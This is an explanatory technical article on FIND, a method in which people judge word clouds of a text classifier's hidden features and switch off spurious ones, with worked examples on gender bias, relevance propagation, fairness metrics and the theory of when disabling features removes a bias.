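# Debugging text classifiers by letting people switch off hidden features

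## How text classifiers absorb the flaws of their training data

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of classes, such as reviews into positive and negative or biographies into occupations. Most modern classifiers are neural networks that learn from examples. A developer collects texts, each with its correct class attached as a label, and a training procedure adjusts the network's numerical weights until its predictions match the labels. The weights can end up encoding any pattern that helps to match the labels, even one unrelated to the task. If most of the surgeons in a collection of biographies are men, the word "he" helps to predict "surgeon", and training will tend to give it weight.

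One way to repair such a classifier is to have a person examine what the network's internal features respond to and switch off the irrelevant ones. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) developed this method for neural text classifiers in *FIND*.

### Hidden features and the final layer

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues divide a classifier into two parts. The feature-extraction part turns an input text into a list of numbers, $\mathbf{f} = [f_1, \dots, f_d]$. Each number is a hidden feature, "hidden" because it is neither the input nor the output. The final layer then multiplies every feature by a weight for each class, adds up the products together with a constant, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities:

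$$\mathbf{p} = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b})$$

Here $\mathbf{W}$ has one row per class and one column per feature, $\mathbf{b}$ holds the constants, and softmax turns any list of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1.

The classifiers in the FIND experiments were small convolutional networks with 30 hidden features. Each feature is a pattern detector that slides over the text two, three or four words at a time and keeps only its strongest match. With two classes, the final layer has just 60 weights and 2 constants, so a person could read it in full, provided that they knew what each feature responds to. One feature of a restaurant-review classifier, for instance, responded to phrases with "delicious" in them, and its weights were 0.137 for the positive class and −0.135 for the negative class. If that feature takes the value 2 on some review, it adds 0.274 to the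 positive score and subtracts 0.27 from the negative one. (Only the difference between the two weights matters, because softmax depends only on differences between scores.)

The hard part is finding out what a feature responds to, because training doesn't label features. The number of features is also a problem, since BERT-base, a widely used pretrained language network, has 768 before its final layer.

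### Spurious cues

A spurious cue is a property of the text that correlates with a label in the training data but is not a reason for that label. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines spuriousness relative to the task. Someone has to decide which properties of the input are relevant, and a correlation between the label and any other property counts as spurious. For example, a pronoun is irrelevant to a person's occupation but is good evidence if the task is to guess their gender.

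The same survey distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that sampling creates. Surgeons are more often men, and a larger sample of biographies would show the same imbalance. But if a few people wrote most of the posts in a collection, their names are informative only within that collection.

A network can use such cues even when the same text contains relevant evidence, partly because training rewards correct labels without specifying how to reach them. Networks also tend to pick up the simpler of two patterns, and a cue can be less noisy than the real evidence. For example, pronouns come in a few fixed forms, while a surgical career can be described in a great many ways.

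A classifier does not necessarily learn every cue in its training data. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested this in *UNMASK* on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In MultiNLI, a standard training set for the task, the word "never" is associated with the label "contradiction" at an odds ratio of 2.86. The researchers had a language model rewrite examples to remove a cue while keeping the meaning, then measured whether the classifier's probability for the associated label fell. BERT depended on nine of the ten cues tested. RoBERTa, a close relative trained on the same data, depended on six, but on none of the contradiction cues that BERT used. On a sentiment task, the procedure found no cues that the model used. Counting words in a dataset can therefore identify possible cues, but only examining the trained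 model can show which ones affect its predictions.

### Too little data, biased data, shifted data

A network trained on too few examples overfits, meaning it learns accidental patterns in its sample. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues caused this deliberately by training on only 500 Yelp restaurant reviews. Accuracy on 38,000 other reviews averaged 72.0% over three training runs. One hidden feature responded to phrases that some readers took for praise, yet its weight was higher for the negative class (0.385) than for the positive one (0.209), presumably because such phrases happened to appear in complaints among the 500 reviews. How many examples are too few depends on the task. The same kind of network, trained on just 100 Amazon reviews, sorted new ones into four product categories with 82.5% accuracy, probably because shoppers tend to mention what they bought.

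Sub-population bias is a higher error rate on texts by or about one group of people than on others. The dataset used most often to study this problem comes from *Bias in Bios* (2019), by De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines in which a name precedes "is a" and an occupation, and kept 397,340 English biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. They took the occupation label from each biography's first sentence and gave the classifier only the rest of the text. They used pronouns to label gender as male or female, which they acknowledge is a simplification. They used 65% of the biographies for training, 10% for validation and 25% for testing.

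Women are 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. A simple classifier based only on which words occur recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones, so women made up 11.6% of the surgeons it got right. Using it to find candidates would worsen the existing imbalance. Swapping the gendered words in each biography and removing first names changed 5.5% of its predictions.

De-Arteaga and colleagues tried deleting names and pronouns before training, which narrowed the gaps but did not close them. Another classifier could still guess a person's gender from the scrubbed texts 65.5% of the time, on a sample where chance is 50%, and words such as "women" and "husband" stood in for the missing pronouns. FIND uses a reduced version of the dataset with two occupations, surgeon and nurse, and 3,832 training biographies. Classifiers trained on it often label female surgeons as nurses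 and male nurses as surgeons.

Dataset shift is a difference between the texts a model was trained on and those it is used on. The usual example is the posts on atheism and Christianity in 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts to online discussion groups. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell the two subjects apart. It scored 94.0% on held-out posts and 57.3% on an evenly split set of web pages on the same subjects, where guessing would give 50%. The word "Posting", which comes from the message headers, appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the Atheism class. Removing the headers did not solve the problem, because the names of prolific posters remained. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues removed headers and footers and still found "Keith", "Gregg" and "Schneider" among the prominent words for Atheism in their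 networks.

An ordinary held-out test exposes overfitting well, because chance patterns in one sample mostly don't recur in another. But it can't expose a classifier's reliance on cues from Keith and Gregg's posts, because they post in the held-out data too.

### Measuring the damage

Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, can be misleading. If 90 of 100 comments are harmless and the other 10 are abusive, a classifier that labels all 100 harmless is 90% accurate but detects no abuse.

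Macro F1 gives each class equal weight instead. A class's precision is the share of texts assigned to it that belong to it, and its recall is the share of texts belonging to it that the classifier finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$, and macro F1 is the plain average of F1 over the classes. In the example, F1 is 0.947 for harmless comments and 0 for abusive ones, so macro F1 is 0.474.

Two formulas are called macro F1. The first averages the F1 scores of the classes. The second averages precision and recall separately over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, calls the second a doppelgänger. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, showed that the two results can differ by as much as 0.5 and can rank classifiers differently. For FIND's Yelp classifier, the two class F1 scores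 are 0.758 and 0.666, which average to 0.712, but the reported macro F1 is 0.732, so it was most likely calculated with the second formula. Macro F1 scores from FIND are comparable with one another, but it would be rash to compare them with another paper's scores without checking the formula.

Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group of examples the model handles worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, form one group for every combination of a label and a spurious attribute. MultiNLI has three labels, and splitting each by whether negation words are present gives six groups. The smallest group, sentences that follow from their premise but contain a negation, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. A BERT model trained in the standard way reached 82.5% accuracy on average and 65.7% on its worst group.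 The measure is still standard, and *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses it as the primary one. It requires group labels, which are annotations showing which cue or group each test example contains, so it does not reveal a bias that nobody thought to annotate.

For bias between groups of people, FIND uses two measures from Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, who had noticed that a classifier for toxic comments gave high toxicity scores to sentences like "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments in their training data but in only 0.5% of comments overall. The measures are the false positive equality difference (FPED) and the false negative equality difference (FNED):

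$$\mathrm{FPED} = \sum_{t \in T} |\mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FPR}_t| \qquad \mathrm{FNED} = \sum_{t \in T} |\mathrm{FNR} - \mathrm{FNR}_t|$$

$T$ is the set of groups. FPR is the false positive rate, the share of true class-0 examples that the model puts in class 1. FNR is the false negative rate, the share of true class-1 examples that it puts in class 0. The subscript $t$ restricts the calculation to texts that mention group $t$, which FIND identifies using lists of words such as "he", "father", "she" and "mother".

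In the surgeon and nurse task, nurse is class 1, so a false positive is a surgeon labeled as a nurse. Suppose this happens to 5% of all surgeons, 2% of male surgeons and 12% of female surgeons. Then FPED is |0.05 − 0.02| + |0.05 − 0.12| = 0.03 + 0.07 = 0.10. A value of 0 would mean that both groups had the same false positive rate. Before any debugging, the actual FIND classifiers had large gaps in error rates between men and women, with an FPED of 0.250 and an FNED of 0.338, despite an accuracy of 95.1%.

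These sums discard direction, so swapping the men's and women's rates in the example, with the overall rate unchanged, would give the same 0.10. They can also fall because results for the favoured group get worse. And they depend on the score at which the model switches from one class to the other. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) warn in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text* that the choice of this score can change the results drastically.

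### From correcting words to correcting features

Once a measurement shows a flaw, a person can try to fix it. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, reviewed 15 studies of this and described them with one scheme. A developer, domain expert, end user or hired crowd worker receives an explanation of the model and gives feedback on it, and the feedback is then used to update the model. The update can change the weights directly, change the training data, or constrain a new round of training.

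The earliest studies in the review, from 2009 and 2010, used Naive Bayes, a simple classifier in which every word has its own weight for each class. In some of them, people corrected the classifier by adjusting a word's importance on a bar chart. Neural networks can't be corrected this way because no single weight in them represents a word's influence on a class. Ribeiro and colleagues got around this with LIME, a technique that estimates how much each word contributed to a single prediction by deleting words from the text at random and measuring how the prediction changes. Crowd workers marked the words that should not have counted, and the researchers retrained the classifier without them. Explanations of single predictions became the norm, and 13 of the 15 studies use them.

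FIND is the only one of the 15 that asks for feedback on hidden features. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues criticized working one prediction at a time because it addresses only the errors that the examples at hand reveal, and because corrections that each look sensible can together make the model worse. The final layer can use a hidden feature for every text, so one decision about that feature applies to all of them. However, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni acknowledge that a summary of a whole model can hide small faults, and that FIND worked better on glaring problems such as gender bias than on the subtler shift from one kind of product review to another. As of 2021, they knew of no study that had tested which way of using feedback suits which task or type of model.

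## How a person inspects and disables hidden features

To use FIND (Feature Investigation and Disabling), a person needs only a trained classifier and its training texts. They make a picture of the phrases that activate each hidden feature, ask people which class each picture fits, and switch off the features whose weights disagree with the answers. Then they retrain the final layer. The procedure is easiest to follow in the small convolutional networks that Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues used, because each feature value comes from a single short phrase.

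### From 150 words to 30 numbers

The network first replaces each word with its GloVe vector, a list of 300 numbers. These vectors, computed in advance from a large body of text, are similar for words with similar uses and stay fixed while the classifier trains. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues cut longer texts and padded shorter ones to exactly 150 words.

A filter that spans two words has 600 weights, one for each number in two neighbouring vectors. At each position in the text, the network multiplies the numbers by the weights, then adds up the products and a constant. It replaces negative totals with zero and keeps only the largest, a step known as max-pooling. For filter $i$:

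$$f_i = \max_t \, \max(0,\; \mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{u}_t + c_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{u}_t$ is the word vectors in the window starting at position $t$, joined end to end, and $\mathbf{w}_i$ and $c_i$ are the filter's weights and constant. Ten of the 30 filters span two words, ten span three and ten span four.

The filters contain 27,030 trained numbers, and nobody could tell what a filter detects by reading its weights. A two-word filter scores 149 word pairs in each text, but max-pooling keeps only the highest score, so the other pairs don't affect the prediction. A person can therefore look at the highest-scoring pairs instead of the weights.

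A filter has to pick a phrase even from a text that contains nothing like its pattern, so some winning phrases are meaningless. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, call these low-scoring phrases accidental. They set a threshold for each filter in a movie-review classifier and replaced every winning score below it with zero. This discarded about 44% of the scores, and accuracy rose slightly.

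### Layer-wise relevance propagation

FIND uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to find the words that contributed to a feature value. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) developed LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* to show which pixels led an image classifier to its decision. LRP divides a number the network has computed among the values it was computed from. It then divides each share in the same way, layer by layer, back to the original input. These shares are called relevance.

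Suppose that a unit $k$ in the network computes its value from $n$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, with weights $w_{jk}$ and a constant $b_k$. Spreading the constant evenly over the inputs, the contribution of input $j$ is

$$z_{jk} = x_j w_{jk} + \frac{b_k}{n}$$

If unit $k$ has relevance $R_k$, input $j$ receives a share in proportion to its contribution:

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{z_{jk}}{\epsilon + \sum_{j'=1}^{n} z_{j'k}} \, R_k$$

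An input that feeds several units adds up the shares it receives from them.

The small number $\epsilon$ is a stabiliser. Without it, the shares can become enormous when contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 3 and −2.99, the total is 0.01, and a relevance of 1 splits into 300 and −299. A stabiliser of 0.01 doubles the denominator, which halves the shares to 150 and −149.5. These add up to 0.5, so the stabiliser has absorbed half of the relevance.

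Bach and colleagues add $\epsilon$ when the total is zero or positive and subtract it when the total is negative, so the denominator always moves away from zero. The formula in FIND always adds $\epsilon$, which could bring a total just below zero closer to zero. This problem doesn't arise for convolutional features, because a feature with any relevance to distribute has a positive total. FIND also sets $\epsilon$ to $10^{-7}$, which does little more than prevent division by zero.

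Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, were the first to apply LRP to text. A word enters the network as a list of numbers, so they add up the relevance of those numbers to get one score for the word. At the max-pooling step, the phrase with the highest value receives all the relevance.

They tested the scores by deleting words from newsgroup posts that their classifier had labeled correctly, starting with the words scored most relevant. Accuracy fell faster than when they deleted words at random or in order of a gradient-based score. This is decent evidence that LRP finds the words a prediction depends on.

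In FIND, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues use LRP to explain hidden features rather than predictions. They start from one feature at a time, with its own value as the relevance to distribute, and leave out the final layer. If LRP started from the output, a word's score would combine its effects through all 30 features and their final-layer weights. The result might show that "she" counted towards "nurse" in one biography without showing which feature was responsible, so a person wouldn't know which one to switch off.

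This choice makes the calculation simple for a convolutional network. One filter that Jacovi and colleagues trained on electronics reviews gave the phrase "still working perfect" a score of 6.42, of which "still" contributed 1.58, "working" 1.22 and "perfect" 3.62. Starting LRP from that feature would return the same three numbers and a zero for every other word in the review, because the feature's relevance and the total in the denominator are both 6.42. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues point out that cropping the words with non-zero relevance is equivalent to taking the phrase that max-pooling selected. LRP therefore isn't strictly needed here, but it matters more for networks in which a feature depends on the whole text.

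### One word cloud per feature

To draw a feature's word cloud, a program runs all the training texts through the network and collects the feature's winning phrases. It prints them in one picture, with larger type for higher feature values. One cloud in FIND contains "love love", "love my" and "loves his". Accidental phrases have low values, so they appear in small or illegible type.

A word cloud leaves out the phrases that a filter suppresses. Another of the electronics-review filters gave "is extremely useful" a score of 9.5 but "is not useful" only 2.86, because "not" in the middle position subtracted 3.4. A person looking at the cloud would see the praise but couldn't tell whether the filter handles negation.

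Word clouds can also mislead because each filter covers only a few words. In a Yelp classifier, Jacovi and colleagues found a filter for the positive class that responded to phrases like "was super intriguing" and, almost as strongly, to "go wrong bringing". Yelp reviewers mostly write "go wrong" after "can't" or "won't", so the filter was detecting praise, but its three-word window cut off the negation. Someone who saw "go wrong" in large type could reasonably take it for a complaint.

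Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also tried LSTMs, networks that read a text word by word and keep a memory of earlier words. Features in these networks can be negative as well as positive, so each one needed two word clouds. One showed the three words in each training text that raised the feature most, and the other showed the three that lowered it most. The results were less promising, and the researchers suspected that the clouds described the features badly. Their published code supports only convolutional networks.

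### The question and the vote

To distinguish surgeons from nurses, ten workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, judged each word cloud as "surgeon", "nurse" or "it could be either". They had firm instructions not to treat gender-related terms as a sign of either occupation. Without these instructions, workers who associate nursing with women might match a cloud of "she" and "her" to "nurse", and their votes would confirm the bias the exercise was supposed to remove.

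The final layer's weights also show which class the model uses a feature as evidence for, which is the class with the larger weight. With two classes, a person can identify it from the sign of the difference between the weights. The signs of the individual weights are enough only when one is positive and the other negative. Both weights of the faulty restaurant-review feature described earlier were positive, and the feature counted as evidence for "negative" because that weight was larger.

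FIND keeps a feature only if the majority vote picks the class that the feature's weights favour. A word cloud of pronouns should fail this test because it could suggest either class. A word cloud of praise also fails if the weights tie it to negative reviews. Disabling that feature is a little wasteful, since it detects something useful and only its weights are wrong. Refitting the weights on the same reviews might well reproduce the mistake, and FIND doesn't let people correct a weight by hand.

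In a review of research on how people give feedback to models, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni report that lay people in particular are not good at adjusting the numbers in an explanation. This is a reason not to ask people for weights, and choosing a class is much easier for them.

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues used a finer scale in a preliminary experiment to rank features by quality. Workers could say that a cloud "mostly" or "partially" conveyed positive or negative sentiment, or that it conveyed neither. Each answer scored from −2 to 2 depending on how well it agreed with the weights, and the researchers averaged the ten scores. With four product categories, that scale would have needed nine options, which they thought too many, so workers chose one category or none. "None" scored 0, and any other answer scored the feature's weight for the chosen category, rescaled so that the smallest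 of its four weights became 0 and the largest 1.

### Switching a feature off

To disable features, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues add a mask to the final layer:

$$\mathbf{p} = \mathrm{softmax}((\mathbf{W} \odot \mathbf{Q})\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b})$$

The mask $\mathbf{Q}$ is a table of the same shape as $\mathbf{W}$, and $\odot$ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. At first every entry of $\mathbf{Q}$ is 1, so the mask changes nothing. Disabling feature $i$ means filling column $i$ of $\mathbf{Q}$ with zeros. The network still computes the feature, but it no longer affects any class's score.

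In a made-up example, a classifier with three features and no constants processes a biography of a female surgeon. The biography mentions surgery, uses "she" several times and includes a little about patient care.

| Hidden feature | Value | Surgeon weight | Nurse weight | Added to surgeon score | Added to nurse score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery phrases | 1.0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
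| "she", "her" | 2.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 | 2.0 |
| Patient care | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | | | | −0.6 | 0.6 |

The probability of "nurse" is $e^{0.6}/(e^{0.6}+e^{-0.6})$, or about 0.77, so the classifier gets her occupation wrong. The pronouns outweigh the surgery phrases.

Now suppose that people look at the three clouds. They match the surgery cloud to "surgeon" and the patient-care cloud to "nurse", as the weights do, and say that the pronoun cloud could be either. The second column of the mask becomes zero:

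$$\mathbf{Q} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The surgeon score rises to 1.5 − 0.1 = 1.4 and the nurse score falls to −1.4. The probability of "surgeon" is now $e^{1.4}/(e^{1.4}+e^{-1.4})$, about 0.94. A man whose biography had the same surgery and patient-care values, and no "she" or "her", would have received 0.94 even before the change.

### Refitting the final layer

The mask can also cause new mistakes, because the classifier learned the remaining weights while the disabled features were still available. In the example, it recognised nurses mainly by pronouns, so it learned only a small weight for the patient-care feature. Suppose a female nurse's biography has a lot about patient care (2.0), the same pronoun value (2.0) and a mention of assisting in surgery (0.5). The original classifier gave "nurse" a probability of 0.96. With the pronoun feature masked, her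 nurse score is −0.75 + 0.4 = −0.35, the probability drops to 0.33, and the classifier labels her a surgeon.

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues therefore retrain the final layer on the original training data. If this raised the nurse weight for patient care from 0.2 to 1.0 and lowered the surgeon weight from −0.2 to −1.0, the nurse would return to 0.92. The surgeon would fall only from 0.94 to 0.88.

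Refitting changes only the final layer's weights and constants. The mask stays fixed, so disabled features stay off. With 12 of the 30 features off in a two-class task, refitting adjusts 36 weights and 2 constants. The filters are also frozen, so the word clouds people judged still describe the features in use. If the filters could change, one that used to detect surgery phrases might start responding to "she". Refitting can still bring back some of the bias through the remaining features, because gender helps predict the labels in the original data.

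### What the method costs

The work grows with the number of features. At ten answers per cloud, a network with 30 features needs 300 answers, and BERT-base, with 768 features, would need 7,680. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest that disabling attention heads would be more efficient for such a model. Attention heads determine how much each word's representation draws on the other words, and BERT-base has 144 of them. Showing people what a head does would still be a problem, because a head does not select a single phrase as a convolutional filter does.

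Mixed features are a harder problem because more labour doesn't solve it. Some features in the surgeon and nurse classifiers responded to phrases such as "his surgical expertise", where "surgical" is a good reason to predict "surgeon" and "his" is a bad one. Most workers matched these features' word clouds to the occupation, so the features stayed on. The mask can only switch a whole feature on or off, so its user has to either keep the pronouns or lose the evidence about surgery. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues expect FIND to work better on networks trained to keep different kinds of information in separate features. Later researchers have instead used sparse autoencoders to split up the features of existing networks.

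The clouds can also expose sensitive text, because they consist of phrases copied from the training data. This hardly matters for restaurant reviews, but the clouds of a classifier trained on medical records could show patients' names or diagnoses to whoever judges them. A hospital could ask its own doctors instead of crowd workers, but they would need permission to see the records and time to go through every cloud.

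## Theory: when disabling a feature can remove a bias

After a person disables a hidden feature, the spurious cue behind it may still reach the final layer through other features. The disabled feature may also have carried evidence that the classifier needs. Simple models of both problems predict when FIND will reduce a bias and when refitting will bring it back.

### Redundant features

Suppose that two hidden features both respond to "she" and "her" and always take the same value. Their weights are $w_1$ and $w_2$, so the cue's total weight is $s = w_1 + w_2$. In the training data the cue matches the label so well that the prediction error, $(1-s)^2$, is lowest at $s = 1$. Training often adds a ridge penalty, a charge on the sum of the squared weights that keeps them small. With a penalty strength of 0.1, training minimises

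$$(1-s)^2 + 0.1\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$$

For a given total $s$, the penalty is smallest when both weights are $s/2$, which makes it $0.05s^2$. The penalized loss is then lowest at $s = 1/1.05 = 0.952$, with a weight of 0.476 on each feature.

Disabling one feature halves the cue's total weight to 0.476. Refitting then reduces the training error by raising the remaining feature's weight. With one feature left, the penalty is $0.1s^2$ and the minimum is at $s = 1/1.1 = 0.909$. The classifier therefore keeps 95% of its original reliance on the cue, even though the disabled feature was correctly identified as bad.

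With $k$ identical copies, the total weight is $s = k/(k+0.1)$. Ten copies give 0.990, and disabling nine of them still leaves 0.909 after refitting. Without a penalty, a single remaining copy regains the full weight of 1. These numbers are illustrative, because FIND's final layer minimises a different error measure and real features are rarely exact copies. If FIND behaves similarly, a bias should fall when people disable features and rise again on refitting, unless they disable nearly all the features that carry the cue.

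Skipping the refit would avoid the rebound, but in this example half of the cue's weight would remain, and so would any new mistakes that the mask causes. A better remedy is to refit on data in which the cue doesn't predict the label, as last-layer retraining on balanced data does. A heavier penalty also helps. At a strength of 10, disabling one of two copies lowers the cue's total weight from 0.167 to 0.083, and refitting raises it only to 0.091. But such a penalty would shrink the weights on genuine evidence just as much.

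The rebound is also weaker when a feature that detects real evidence can take some of the weight. Suppose we add such a feature, and it happens to agree with the cue on every training example. All three features then get a weight of 0.323, so the cue's total is 0.645. If someone disables one copy of the cue and refits, the two remaining features get 0.476 each, so the cue's total falls to 0.476. Disabling the other copy as well and refitting would give the real evidence a weight of 0.909. Refitting on flawed data can therefore help if people have disabled most of the copies, as it did for SHIFT, a later method that disables features of sparse autoencoders.

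Because FIND freezes its filters, the weight can move only to features that already exist. If a network's earlier layers keep training, the network can build new features. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes experiments that penalised a model during training for using the direction in its internal activity that encoded a spurious cue. The model rebuilt the cue in other directions. In one setting, the direction that best detected the cue turned by as much as 62 degrees.

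A bias can survive the removal of a feature if another feature carries nearly the same information. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) covers image classifiers that base their predictions on a list of named concepts. One of them used "bookcase", which mostly indicated that a photograph was taken indoors. After it was retrained in the ordinary way without the spurious concepts, "bedroom" was among its top concepts instead. However, the same kind of retraining did remove "male face" and "female face" from a hair-colour classifier, so substitution isn't inevitable.

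### Mixed features

A convolutional filter can detect several unrelated kinds of phrase, because its score for a phrase is the sum of a separate score for each word position. Jacovi and colleagues used these position scores to group the phrases that activate a filter. For the Yelp filter that responded to both "was super intriguing" and "go wrong bringing", they found two groups. One contained 83% of the phrases, which scored highest on the third word. The other contained the remaining 17%, including the "go wrong" phrases, which got nearly all their score from the first two words.

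Both groups were praise, so nobody would need to separate them. But if the 17% had been the names of prolific reviewers, disabling the filter to remove them would have removed the 83% as well. Showing people a separate word cloud for each group would reveal the problem but wouldn't solve it.

Redundancy helps because, if other features also detect praise, refitting can give them the weight that the disabled filter had. FIND should therefore work best when a few features detect the spurious cue and many detect the real evidence. It should work worst when the same features detect both, as happens with gender and occupation in some of the surgeon and nurse classifiers.

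Sometimes no choice of features to disable will work. Let $a$ be the amount of surgical content in a biography, and let $g$ be a gender signal, positive for men and negative for women. Suppose that the network computes two mixed features:

$$f_1 = a + g \qquad f_2 = a - g$$

A final layer that weights the two features equally computes $f_1 + f_2 = 2a$, which contains no gender signal. Disabling either feature would leave the other's gender signal uncancelled, creating a bias in a classifier that had none. A person looking at the two word clouds would see gendered phrases in both and might well disable one or both.

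In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) studied how often networks mix features like this. They used Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which land birds mostly appear against land and water birds against water. They knew which pixels belonged to the bird, so they could rank every hidden feature by how much it depended on the background. They then trained a linear classifier on only the features most related to the bird.

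For ResNet-50, an image network with 2,048 features, keeping only the best 100 raised worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 67.7%. The researchers also rotated the representation at random before choosing features, so that each new feature blended the old ones. Selection then no longer helped, which indicates that the original features had kept bird and background partly separate. For DINOv2, a newer network, selection made the results worse even without a rotation, probably because its individual features already mixed bird and background.

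A learned linear transformation separated bird from background much better than selection did. With it, the ResNet-50 classifier reached 78.7% on its worst group, close to the 82.9% the researchers got by training on balanced data. However, the transformation required background labels, and the researchers balanced the groups when fitting it. Although the experiment used images, it suggests that disabling single features can fall well short even when the person disabling them knows exactly what each one responds to.

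### Cues that the task needs

The classifier can do without the cue discussed so far, but it needs many other cues in language. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish cues that are irrelevant to a label from cues that are necessary for it but not sufficient. Replacing "Spielberg" with another director's name in "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" would not change the sentiment. But if a text says that a differential adds up to a hefty sum over time, the claim that it "will not grow" contradicts the text, and removing "not" removes the contradiction.

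They define the distinction with two probabilities from the theory of causation. For a cue $x$ and a label $y$, the probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that changing the cue would change the label, among texts that have both. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the cue would produce the label, among texts that have neither:

$$\mathrm{PN} = P\big(Y(X \neq x) \neq y \mid X = x,\ Y = y\big)$$

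$$\mathrm{PS} = P\big(Y(X = x) = y \mid X \neq x,\ Y \neq y\big)$$

$Y(\cdot)$ is the label the text would have after the change. A director's name has a low PN and a low PS, while "not" has a high PN and a low PS. Estimating these probabilities takes some human judgement, since someone has to label the altered texts or infer their labels.

Joshi and colleagues used natural language inference to test what happens when a network loses an irrelevant cue and when it loses a necessary one. For the irrelevant cue, they added "!!" to a quarter of the MultiNLI examples, chosen so that 90% of them were neutral. The necessary cue was word overlap, the share of words in the second sentence that also occur in the first. "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "the actor paid the doctor", but replacing "actor" with "teacher" in just one of the sentences breaks the inference. Overlap isn't sufficient,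 because "the doctor paid the actor" overlaps just as much with the first sentence and doesn't follow from it.

They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on data balanced so that neither cue predicted the label. Then they applied iterative null-space projection, which trains a linear classifier to detect a cue, removes the direction it uses, and repeats. Removing "!!" had little effect on the task. Word overlap became hard to detect only after about 300 rounds. By then, accuracy had dropped sharply on the minority group, which includes pairs with high overlap in which the second sentence does not follow from the first. The network had combined overlap with other information it needed, so removing one removed the other. The number of rounds also suggests that overlap was encoded with a lot of redundancy, although some rounds probably removed other information.

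Joshi and colleagues also measured how easily a linear classifier could extract each cue after training on balanced data. On their measure, where higher means easier, "!!" fell from 47.6 to 10.2, while word overlap went from 3.5 to 3.6. One would expect this if a good model needs to track overlap but not exclamation marks. When a cue is necessary, the goal should be to teach the network how the cue combines with its context, which disabling features can't do.

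This is a problem for FIND, because the question workers answer is close to a test of sufficiency. Someone who sees a cloud of "not", "never" and "no" would reasonably answer that it could be either class, and the feature would be disabled. In a small convolutional network the damage may be limited. The final layer only adds up features, so a pure "not" feature shifts the score by the same amount per unit of activation whether the review says "not good" or "not bad". A network with further layers after the feature could use it properly, so disabling it would do more damage. A cloud of phrases can't show word overlap at all. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues acknowledge that extending FIND to natural language inference would require a way to show relationships between two texts.

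More recently, Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, switched off features of the language model Gemma-2-9B that matter for some answers but not others. They identified the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activity as a sum of many features, few of them active at once. They asked the model to match names with genders and races, where gender and race are relevant, and professions with the same categories, where they are not. Disabling the features with the largest estimated effect on its gender answers for names reduced gender stereotyping of professions by 6.1% and raised accuracy on names by 0.8%. Doing the same for race reduced stereotyping by 34.2% and accuracy on names by 2.1%.

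Shan and Mueller also asked the model which level of education each profession requires, a case where the association is sometimes legitimate. The same approach increased bias by 75.5%, measured against US labour statistics, because the model began to answer "Bachelor's" for almost everything. This partly fits the distinction between irrelevant and necessary cues, but the choice of features evidently mattered too. Bias fell by about 31% when they instead disabled features whose activity correlated with education levels.

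### Erasing a direction instead of a feature

Linear concept erasure is an alternative to disabling features one by one. It treats a cue as a direction in the space of all hidden features and removes that direction. For the mixed pair above, it could remove the difference $f_1 - f_2$, which contains only gender, and keep the sum.

The best-known method is least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that no linear classifier can predict a concept better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average feature vector. If the average biography of a man and the average biography of a woman have identical feature values, a final layer can't use gender to reduce its expected error in predicting gender. An equivalent condition is that every feature has zero covariance with gender. LEACE achieves this with the formula

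$$r(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{W}^{+}\mathbf{P}\mathbf{W}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}])$$

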